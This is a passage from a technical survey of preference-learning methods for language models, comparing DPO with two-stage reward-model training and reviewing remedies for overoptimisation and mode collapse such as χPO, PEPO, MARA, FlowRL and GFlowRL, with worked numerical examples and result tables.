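Accuracy on a test set doesn't determine which method produces the better policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the best policy each method could reach, as measured by the KL-penalised objective with the true reward. They assume unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference policy, so D is no longer missing from the data. The comparison then depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy can represent the tilted target.

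| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the tilted target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| No | No | Either can win; equal if both models have the same limitations |

DPO can do worse than two-stage training when the policy is limited. For example, suppose three responses have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and true rewards of 1, 1 and −5. The policy can't distinguish the last two, so it can only scale their probabilities by the same factor. Their average reward, weighted by reference probability, is −1. With the correct reward model and β = 1, two-stage training raises the probability of the first response from 0.4 to 0.83.

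DPO fits the policy using only win rates. The first response ties with the second and beats the third 99.8% of the time, which averages to a win rate of 67% against the pair. DPO fits that average by giving the first response a probability of 57%. The objective is 0.27 for two-stage training and 0.08 for DPO. A response can't lose more than 100% of its comparisons, so the win rate hardly reflects how bad the third response is. An explicit reward model can recover the full reward gap, which can then be used to train the policy.

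The reverse happens when the reward model is too weak to distinguish two responses that the policy could have treated differently. A policy trained on that reward model never learns the difference, whereas DPO would have learned it directly from the comparisons. Shi and colleagues suggest this may explain why DPO beat PPO in one of the original DPO paper's experiments, where the reward model was small and briefly trained.

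If the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, DPO and two-stage training give equally good policies. In that case, online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy and labels them during training, can outperform both. If the reward model is adequate but the policy is too limited to represent the target, online DPO can't always make up for that.

Shi and colleagues think a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too limited to represent the function it has to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy writes one token at a time. The probability it assigns to the first token must reflect how good all the possible continuations are and how likely the reference policy is to produce them. The policy therefore has to learn a more complicated function than the reward model does, even if the reward is simple.

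They use the same idea to show that DPO can need more data than training a separate reward model. In their example, a response has two tokens and its true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model fitted to use few features shrinks roughly as √(k · log d / n). DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because the value of the continuations makes every feature matter.

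These rates favour the reward model only while n is below about d²/(k · log d). With 4,096 features, of which 10 matter, that threshold is about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. Razin and colleagues object that the result depends on an unusual form of reward model and on a fitting method tailored to this particular reward. The result proves that DPO can be less efficient with data, but not that it usually is.

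Shi and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory, though on a small scale. They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated another reward model as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones, especially with fewer comparisons.

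### Distilling an explicit reward model

One remedy is to bring back a separate reward model but keep DPO's simple training. Fisch and colleagues first fit an explicit reward model r̂ₑ to the comparisons. They then train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the explicit ones, by minimising the average of

[ (r̂ₑ(y) − r̂ₑ(y′)) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) ]².

If the explicit reward model scores A one point above C, the loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 and rises beyond that, so driving C's probability to zero no longer lowers the loss. If the pairs cover all possible responses, the best policy is the tilted target for the explicit reward. The pairs don't need human labels, so developers can sample as many as they like and score them in advance.

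Distillation replaces DPO's infinite reward gaps with the reward model's finite ones, but it doesn't constrain D until D appears in a pair. The policy then also learns any error in the reward model's score for D.

Fisch and colleagues therefore add a pessimistic version, which uses several plausible reward models and maximises the improvement over the reference policy according to the least favourable one. Each candidate reward model has its own tilted target, and they show that the solution is the target with the smallest KL(π₀‖π). This result requires the set of candidates to include averages of its members. For example, if two responses are equally likely and two reward models favour different ones, the safest policy is the reference itself, which is the tilted target for the average of the two reward models but not for either alone.

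In practice, the pessimistic version adds KL(π₀‖π) to the loss as a penalty, and developers can add the same term to ordinary DPO. The penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference can produce, so the probability of C can't fall to zero. The penalty also rises as A and B become rare, and equals 5.5 for the worst policy in the freed-probability table.

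Their main experiment trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, with a separately trained reward model standing in for the true reward. They varied how often the longer summary was the preferred one, from 20% to 80% of pairs, to create a misleading link between length and quality. Distillation, especially the pessimistic version, did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. One variant used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases, which would be harder for developers who, unlike the researchers, don't know how their data are biased.

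### Chi-squared regularisation

Another remedy changes a single function in DPO. Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add their chi-squared penalty on the coverage coefficient to the KL penalty. With z = π(y)/π₀(y), the implicit reward changes from β · log z to

β · (z + log z).

The resulting method is called χPO. The extra z greatly increases the penalty on responses that become many times more common than under the reference. In the running example at β = 0.25, the faulty proxy raised D's odds against A 2,981-fold with the KL penalty alone. With both penalties, the optimum raises D's probability only about sevenfold, to 0.7%. Its average true reward is 0.97, compared with at most 0.91 at any β with the KL penalty alone. But at β = 0.01, even with both penalties, D's probability reaches 20% and the policy is worse than the reference.

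Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's regret against any comparison policy shrinks as √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of preference comparisons. They also construct a case in which DPO's regret shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. With a million preference comparisons, 1/log n is about 0.07 and 1/√n is 0.001.

The guarantee relies on three assumptions:

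- the responses in the data come from the reference policy;
- the policy can represent the optimum for the combined penalty;
- the implicit reward gap between any two responses stays below a fixed limit, for every policy that training could choose.

The last assumption deals with the freed-probability problem. If implicit rewards can differ by at most 4 and β is 0.25, the new formula limits D to about 1.4%. Under DPO's formula, the same limit would let D become almost nine million times more common, which is effectively no restriction. But χPO enforces the limit by clipping the implicit-reward gaps between responses in the data. If D never appears in the data, the loss itself doesn't keep it rare. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on the comparison policy's coverage, which developers don't know.

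In experiments that the authors call preliminary, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured win rates at the end of training.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

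With the usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO perform equally well to within the margin of error. χPO tolerates a small β and long training much better than DPO, but it still overoptimises. At β = 0.05, its win rate fell by about eight points between the second and fourth pass.

### An ensemble of DPO policies

The assumption that the data come from the reference policy is often false. UltraFeedback, a popular set of comparisons, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. Someone who fine-tunes a small model on it can't compute how likely GPT-4 was to give each response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that doesn't need this information.

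PEPO divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-like policy on each. For every response it takes the lowest probability that any of these policies gives, after a correction that puts them on a common scale, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose three policies have all eliminated C but moved its probability to different places. Ignoring the correction, the calculation is:

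| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| Policy 2 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 |
| Policy 3 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |
| Lowest value | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| Rescaled | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 |

The combined policy answers D only 2% of the time because D stayed rare in one of the three policies. If D had become common in all three, taking the minimum wouldn't help. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness. Such a shared error is a real possibility here, since the policies start from the same reference and share its architecture.

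Rescaling would require listing every possible response, which is infeasible, so PEPO samples a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest value. In the example, it would accept about one sample in ten. Barla and colleagues use a faster approximation for their main experiments, which combines the policies token by token.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's regret depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, even when the policy that generated the responses is unknown. The proof treats each response separately, so nothing learned about one carries over to another, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is too large to be informative. χPO's guarantee covers more general policies but requires the data to come from the reference policy. Barla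 and colleagues describe finding a method that avoids both restrictions as an open problem.

Experiments comparing DPO with PEPO, an ensemble method, used models of 7 to 34 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes over the data and then dropped markedly, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once the ensemble had two or three members. Larger ensembles of the 7-billion-parameter models did worse because each member had less data. Stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss didn't select the best policy.

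Barla and colleagues also tested χPO and DPO with an added imitation term, which is closely related to the pessimistic DPO of Fisch and colleagues. They report the best pass for each method.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

This test of χPO comes from researchers who didn't design it but had a competing method to promote. The test is also hard for χPO because the data violate its assumption about where responses come from. χPO still clearly outperformed the imitation term on Mistral, while the difference on Llama was within the margin of error. The ranking is consistent with a proof by Huang and colleagues that the imitation term alone can't guarantee protection against overoptimisation unless the set of possible policies satisfies a convexity condition that language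 models don't meet.

PEPO has higher win rates, but it must run every member of the ensemble for each answer. It also doesn't produce a single set of model weights that developers could train further. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend it only as the last stage of training.

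## Mode-seeking: three different causes of narrow output

In the running example, a policy that always answers A earns the highest possible true reward but never produces B, which is just as good. This narrowing, which researchers call mode-seeking or mode collapse, has three possible causes. Researchers often blame the choice of KL divergence, which determines which parts of a broad target the policy drops if it can't represent the whole target. The target itself may also be narrow, or training may favour whichever response is already ahead.

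### When the policy can't represent the target

There are two KL divergences between a policy π and a target q:

- reverse KL: KL(π‖q) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/q(y));
- forward KL: KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/π(y)).

Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so it mainly penalises the policy for giving responses that are rare under the target. Forward KL averages over the target's responses and is infinite if the policy never gives one of them. Apart from a constant, the KL-penalised objective is −β times the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted target q, so policy-gradient training with the usual penalty minimises reverse KL. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this also holds within any restricted set of policies, where the best policy is the one closest to q in reverse KL.

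Minimizing reverse KL does not make a policy drop a mode if the policy can represent the target, although textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. For the true reward at β = 1, the target gives A and B a probability of 0.458 each. A policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of 0.78 from this target, while the target itself has zero. *TMPO* (2026) gives a strong version of the usual argument for mode-seeking, that a policy can collapse to one mode "without penalty" because a response with zero probability adds nothing to reverse KL. But the probability taken from that response has to go to other responses, which adds to the divergence.

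The textbook description is right for a policy that can't represent its target. Suppose the target consists of four greetings, and the policy has to choose the first and second words independently. The best it can do under each divergence is:

| Greeting | Target | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good morning | 49% | 25% | 95.3% |
| Dear sir | 49% | 25% | 0.06% |
| Good sir | 1% | 25% | 2.3% |
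| Dear morning | 1% | 25% | 2.3% |

Forward KL keeps both proper greetings, but half the output is odd mixtures. Reverse KL nearly eliminates the mixtures, but it also nearly eliminates "Dear sir", though it could equally well have kept that greeting and dropped the other. If the policy's choice of second word could depend on the first, it would match the target exactly under either divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast with a two-peaked curve. A single bell curve fitted by reverse KL covers only one peak, but a flexible distribution recovers both peaks with either divergence.

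*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that models which write one token at a time can't capture every distribution that comes from scoring whole responses, even though they choose each token based on the earlier ones. The tilted target comes from scoring whole responses, but the proof doesn't establish how large the gap is for the targets developers actually use.

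When a policy can't reach the target distribution, lowering β can make its output narrower. In a toy case from Dymetman, three of five possible answers are correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference policy's proportions among the correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. With β below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective. The target would score higher than both, but a policy that can't reach it may lose a lot of variety for a small gain in accuracy.

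### Does DPO fit the target differently?

Ji and colleagues argue that policy-gradient training fits the tilted target by reverse KL and DPO fits it by forward KL. Their argument uses a generalised DPO loss. Draw K responses from the reference policy, compute exp(r/β) for each, and rescale these numbers to sum to 1. Call the results w. Do the same with the ratios π/π₀ and call those results v. The loss is

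−Σ wᵢ · log vᵢ.

As K grows, the average of π/π₀ over the samples approaches 1 and the average of exp(r/β) approaches Z. The loss then approaches −Σ q(y) · log π(y) plus terms that don't depend on the policy, so minimising it is the same as minimising forward KL. Ji and colleagues' own method, EXO, instead minimises Σ vᵢ · log(vᵢ/wᵢ), which approaches reverse KL.

This result applies only loosely to ordinary DPO. The proof requires many responses per prompt and graded weights from a reward model, whereas ordinary DPO uses two responses and a label marking which one is preferred. Also, the difference in divergence changes the best policy only if the policy can't represent the target.

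Ji and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the dataset's chosen ones 64% of the time, compared with 41% for the generalised DPO loss and 52% for PPO. EXO and PPO minimise the same divergence, so the choice of divergence can't explain the 12-point gap between them, and it may not explain all of EXO's lead over DPO. The experiment measured the quality of the summaries but not their variety. Ji and colleagues favour reverse KL because forward KL can put probability on poor responses that lie between the good ones, like "Good sir" in the table.

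### When the target is already narrow

Even a perfect fit gives narrow output if the target is narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues show how to calculate this. Divide the formula for q at one response by the same formula at another, and Z cancels:

q(y)/q(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′) · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

The odds between two responses are their reference odds times exp(reward gap/β). Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.1 the factor is e, or 2.7, and the better response gets 73% of the probability. At β = 0.02 the factor is 148 and the better response gets 99.3%. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor is about 10⁴³. A gap of 0.1 could easily be an error in the reward model, and the target would be just as narrow if it were.

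When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the target keeps the reference odds at every β. Equal rewards are typical in mathematics and code, where a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 19 times as often as another, so does the target. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct ones.

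If the better response is also the rarer one under the reference policy, β determines which response dominates the target distribution. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one response has a reward of 0.75 and the other has a reward of 1, but the reference policy produces the first about 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely in the target at β = 0.132. Raising β makes the common response more likely than the better one, and lowering it does the reverse, so both have a substantial probability only when β is near that value.

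One might hope to keep more variety by penalising forward KL from the reference, KL(π₀‖π), instead of reverse KL. The best policy then has a different form:

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

Here Λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the same two responses, the better one gets:

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
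| 0.02 | 99.3% | 91% |
| 0.001 | almost exactly 100% | 99.5% |

When β is small, the forward-KL penalty narrows the output less than the reverse-KL penalty does. The weaker response's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially, so at β = 0.001 the policy still gives it once in 200 answers. But the output is narrow under both penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, the same as fitting any fixed target by forward KL, so the usual reasons for calling forward KL mass-covering don't automatically apply when it is used as a penalty.

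### Giving all good responses the same probability

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards to make the target broader. Developers set a threshold above which a response counts as good. Among the sampled responses that pass it, the algorithm picks the one most likely under the reference policy as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of each good response y with

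r(z) + β · log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).

Rarer responses get a larger bonus. In the tilted target, the bonus cancels π₀(y), so every good response has the same weight, π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β). Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. MARA still relies on the reward model's scores to identify good responses.

In the simplest test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model produced more often. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

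A narrow target doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs, so something in the training process probably narrowed the output further. With equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's odds between 1 and 2. Unless those odds were already extreme, a policy that matched the target would still give some 2s, and it would never come to prefer 2.

MARA's gains were smaller on realistic tasks. A separate reward model was used to score responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model. The average score was 1.32 with GRPO, 1.45 with MARA using a reverse-KL penalty, and 1.60 with MARA using a forward-KL penalty. GRPO produced 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.1 for reverse-KL MARA and 4.6 for forward-KL MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured by differences in meaning did not improve. In two molecule-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more molecules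 above a lower quality threshold and 11–12% more above a higher one.

### When training favours the response that is ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that maximises expected reward with no penalty. They assume that it chooses directly among a list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient. Write p for an outcome's probability and a for its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Then log(pᵢ/pⱼ) changes at the rate

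pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ.

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but the one the policy samples more often gets a larger update, which makes it even more common.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, which is true under their assumptions, but it can be very slow. Suppose answers A, B and C start at 45%, 35% and 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. When C has fallen to 1%, A is twice as common as B. When C has fallen to 0.1%, A is nearly four times as common, but that takes about ten times as long. Progress slows because the average reward approaches 1 as wrong answers disappear, so the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero.

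Adding a KL penalty to the objective changes the formula, although the paper claims that the result holds regardless of KL regularisation. Once A's odds against B rise above the reference odds, the penalty pushes them back down, and the exact gradient leads to the tilted target instead of total collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty, while a policy trained with one kept some of the base model's diversity but had lower training accuracy.

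### Correcting for how often each outcome appears

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This removes the advantage that common outcomes have. In their idealised setting, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 get 53% and 47%. In practice, the algorithm estimates an outcome's probability from its share of a sampled group and sets a minimum for the estimate to prevent huge weights. The GRPO version is called IPS-GRPO.

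They tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose questions have several valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained policy found.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains are averages over five random seeds, and the GRPO runs included a KL penalty. The causal-graph figure is the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability. The others gave between 17.6% and 42.2%, still above ordinary GRPO.

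The molecule-design results are less convincing. On one task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 good molecules within 5,000 evaluations, while the standard algorithm, REINVENT, found only one. But GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT needed only about 1,430 evaluations to find 100 molecules on a task with the same name and quality threshold. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but a baseline this weak makes the improvement hard to judge.

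Inverse probability scaling is also hard to use with learned reward models. It needs non-negative rewards, and adding a constant to them changes the result, but preference comparisons don't determine that constant. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, C ends up with a probability of zero, but adding 10 to each reward would raise it to 31%. The method also needs a way to recognise when two responses are the same outcome. If every response in a group counts as different, they all have the same estimated probability and the correction has no effect.

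### Strategy collapse in reasoning models

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study a similar narrowing in how models solve problems. They define a strategy as a group of solutions whose probabilities rise and fall together under training updates. On mathematics problems, these groups roughly correspond to methods a person would recognise as different.

They prove that GRPO and two of its variants, without a KL penalty, put most of the probability for a question on one strategy. The proof assumes a small learning rate, long responses and accuracy that never reaches 0 or 100%. They also argue that a model needs many usable strategies to answer varied questions, so the narrowing should eventually make accuracy collapse. In their experiments on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly for every standard method, including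 GRPO with a KL penalty and with a Jensen–Shannon penalty (a symmetric relative of KL). GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was an exception, which they attribute to its having only four possible answers, contrary to an assumption of their theory.

Another theorem shows that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can't always prevent this concentration. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all the probability on that strategy. For the usual KL penalty, this follows from the odds formula. So narrow output in the penalised runs may come from a narrow target as well as from the training process.

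Mesh Learning, a proposed remedy, prompts the model with four solution methods for each training question. It also penalises the model when the probability of one method grows faster than that of the others. On AIME 2026, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B to 56.7%, from 43.3% with the best standard methods. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about four problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the lead was 32.6 points. The prompts alone brought little or no improvement, which suggests that the balancing penalty matters.

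### Is reverse KL to blame?

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) states the common view that current methods are prone to mode collapse because they minimise reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this view in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained models on mathematics and database queries, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With a reverse-KL penalty, pass@k fell for large k, and on tasks unlike the training data it fell further than with no penalty. Their method, which uses forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, beat GRPO on single and repeated attempts.

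But pass@k also fell in models trained with no KL penalty, so reverse KL can't be the only cause. The comparison also changes more than the divergence, because Li and colleagues apply their forward-KL term only to questions that the starting model almost always answers correctly and put no penalty on the harder ones. Apart from a constant, the forward KL from the reference policy is the average of −log π over the reference policy's responses, so minimising it means imitating those responses. The term therefore trains the model on correct answers it could already produce, which Li and colleagues call rehearsal. A fairer comparison would use a reverse-KL penalty limited to the same questions.

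Forward KL helps most when the policy can't represent its target, because it keeps more of the modes. However, it also lowers quality, as the greetings example shows. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) makes the same point about precision, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematics. If the target is narrow, a forward-KL penalty helps only partly, lowering the better response's share from 99.3% to 91% in the two-response example. If training favours whichever response is ahead, a reverse-KL penalty counteracts the drift, so removing it could make the output narrower.

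Developers can often check the target before changing the divergence. They can calculate the odds between a few good responses in the target from the responses' rewards and reference probabilities. If those odds are extreme, a better fit won't add variety. If the policy's output is much narrower than the target, the cause is more likely a limited policy or the training process.

### How DPO can produce narrow output

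DPO can produce narrow output despite its link to forward KL, because a mass-covering fit to a narrow target is still narrow. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.02, a perfect fit under either forward or reverse KL produces the better response 99.3% of the time.

Ordinary DPO also learns from labels that record only the winner. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the dataset compares them once and the annotator happens to choose A. The loss then keeps falling as B becomes less likely relative to A. A graded label of 50% would keep the odds between them the same as in the reference model. Many labels on the same pair, split evenly, would do the same, but preference datasets often have just one label per pair.

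Finally, DPO can move probability from responses in the data to very few others, as in the "blue blue blue blue" example. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, even the chosen responses lost probability, since their implicit rewards fell below zero. Cal-DPO adds a penalty that pulls log(π/π₀) towards 1/(2β) for chosen responses and −1/(2β) for rejected ones, which kept the implicit rewards of chosen responses positive in the same experiment.

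## Distribution matching: what it changes and what it still takes from the reward

Many remedies for narrow output train the policy to match a target distribution of responses rather than maximize average reward. Each of these distribution-matching methods combines the target with a divergence, which measures how far the policy is from it. MARA, for example, changes the target and can keep the usual divergence. These methods use the reward only to define the target, so changing the divergence can't correct an error in the reward.

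### One target, several divergences

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) separates the choice of target from the choice of divergence. It shows that if the policy can represent the target, the target is the best policy under every divergence in a broad family.

They also derive one update rule for the whole family. The policy samples a response y, and the update changes y's log-probability in proportion to a pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward depends only on u = q(y)/π(y), the ratio of y's target probability to its current probability. The table gives the pseudo-rewards, leaving out constants that don't affect the average update. The last two columns use the proxy's tilted target at β = 0.25, with the policy still equal to the reference.

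| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | For A (u = 0.26) | For D (u = 788) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | 0.26 | 788 |
| Reverse KL | log u | −1.3 | 6.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + u)/2) | −0.5 | 6.0 |
| Total variation | ½ if u > 1, otherwise −½ | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Under forward KL, one sample of D has about 3,000 times as much effect on the update as one sample of A. Because D appears only once in a thousand samples, this makes training very noisy. The other divergences limit or dampen that effect. But all four updates stop only when u is 1 for every response, and the policy then gives D 79% of the time.

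Go and colleagues tested four divergences on 13 tasks, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and none was best in every case. Jensen–Shannon often beat forward KL by a wide margin, even when they measured success by forward KL. This advantage must come from easier training rather than a better optimum, because no policy has a lower forward KL than the one that minimises it.

### Distributional policy gradients

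Explicit targets for language models go back to *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), in which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman wanted to control properties of the output as a whole. In their example, every text should be about sports and half should mention a female character. No single text can satisfy or violate the 50% condition, so an ordinary reward, which gives each text a fixed value, doesn't express it directly.

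Many distributions meet such conditions, and Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If the only condition is that 50% of texts mention a female character, that distribution is π₀(y) · exp(λ · φ(y)) / Z, where φ(y) is 1 if the text mentions one and 0 if it doesn't. To find λ, they sample texts from the original model, weight each by exp(λ · φ(y)), and adjust λ until the texts that mention a female character carry 50% of the total weight. If one text in ten originally mentions a female character, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so exp(λ) = 9 and λ is about 2.2.

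This formula gives the relative weight of any text but no way to sample from the target. Khalifa and colleagues solve that with a distributional policy gradient, which minimises forward KL:

1. Sample texts from a proposal distribution, initially the original model.
2. Divide each text's weight, π₀(y) · exp(λ · φ(y)), by its probability under the proposal.
3. Raise the text's log-probability under the policy in proportion to this ratio.
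4. Replace the proposal with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target.

The method doesn't need Z, because leaving it out multiplies every ratio by the same factor and so changes only the step size.

When training on many prompts, leaving out Z changes how much each prompt counts, because each has its own Z. In the running example, the proxy's Z at β = 0.25 is 207, while a prompt whose responses all score zero has a Z of 1. Without division by Z, the first prompt would count 207 times as much as the second. Preference comparisons can't detect a constant added to all of a prompt's scores, yet adding 1 to the first prompt's scores would multiply its weight by another 55. Go and colleagues therefore extended the method to targets that depend on a prompt. More recent methods differ mainly in how they handle Z.

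### FlowRL learns the normalising constant

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from an equation that holds for every response when the policy equals the tilted target:

log Z + log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β = 0.

FlowRL trains the policy to minimize the square of the left side. This loss is the trajectory balance loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. A small three-layer network, trained alongside the policy, predicts log Z from the prompt. For the true reward at β = 1, log Z is 0.865. Before training, the left side is −0.135 for A and 0.865 for C, so the update makes A more likely and C less likely.

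FlowRL minimises reverse KL, even though it aims to cover many modes. Zhu and colleagues choose reverse KL because they can sample from the policy but not from the target distribution. They prove that the trajectory balance loss has the same average gradient as reverse KL, up to a constant factor.

The log Z term has no effect on that average because it multiplies the average gradient of log π, which is zero over the policy's own samples. Replacing log Z with any other number that is the same for every response to the prompt would give the same average update, although a bad choice would add noise.

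That helps explain a result from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*. They replaced FlowRL's learned log Z with random numbers, and average accuracy in mathematics was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original. They also found that the learned network made training unstable. In 55 of 421 steps of a FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded one million.

### GFlowRL estimates it from samples

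GFlowRL drops the extra network. For each prompt, it averages

r(y)/β + log(π₀(y)/π(y))

over the group of responses that training has already sampled, and uses the result as log Z. If the policy has reached the target, this quantity equals log Z for every response. Before then, its expected value is the KL-penalised objective divided by β, or log Z − KL(π‖q). The estimate is therefore too low by the divergence that remains. In the example with the true reward at β = 1, it starts at 0.799 instead of 0.865. The error does little harm, since the estimate serves only as a baseline.

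FlowRL and GFlowRL both divide the log-ratio of policy to reference probability by the number of tokens in the response, because gradients otherwise explode on long chains of reasoning. This division makes the target much sharper, although Liu and colleagues call it a mild approximation when responses have similar lengths. For responses of 1,000 tokens, it has the same effect on the target as dividing β by 1,000.

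FlowRL also rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies them by 15, which corresponds to β = 1/15. By its formula, training should change the relative odds of two 1,000-token responses by a factor of e^15,000 if their rewards are one standard deviation apart. A few hundred training steps can't reach this target. Any variety FlowRL preserves can't come from a soft trade-off between better and worse answers in the target.

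### Matching within a group of samples

*Beyond Mode Collapse* avoids computing the normalising constant Z by comparing only the responses in one sampled group. It gives each response a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α controls how sharply the shares favour high rewards. It computes the policy's shares in the same way from each response's average log-probability per token. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets, added to the usual GRPO loss. The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL, and uses squared error because it keeps gradients bounded.

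Training on a group can preserve only the modes that appear in it. A good response that the policy gives 1% of the time appears in about 8% of groups of eight. The group's target also leaves out the reference policy, so when a rare response has an inflated score, its target share isn't reduced for being rare. If A, B, C and D each appear once in a group, D's target share is 76% with the proxy rewards and α = 1, compared with 0.8% in the tilted target at β = 1. The KL penalty in the GRPO loss may still limit D's probability.

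The paper calls its method DMPO. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same abbreviation for a method with almost the opposite aim. That method trains image generators on preference pairs and minimises reverse KL so that they concentrate on the main mode of the target.

### f-GRPO measures a different divergence

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also offers a choice of divergences. Its method, f-GRPO, divides sampled responses into those with above-average and below-average rewards. The loss estimates a divergence between these two groups, rather than between the policy and a target, and minimising the loss raises the probability of the above-average group.

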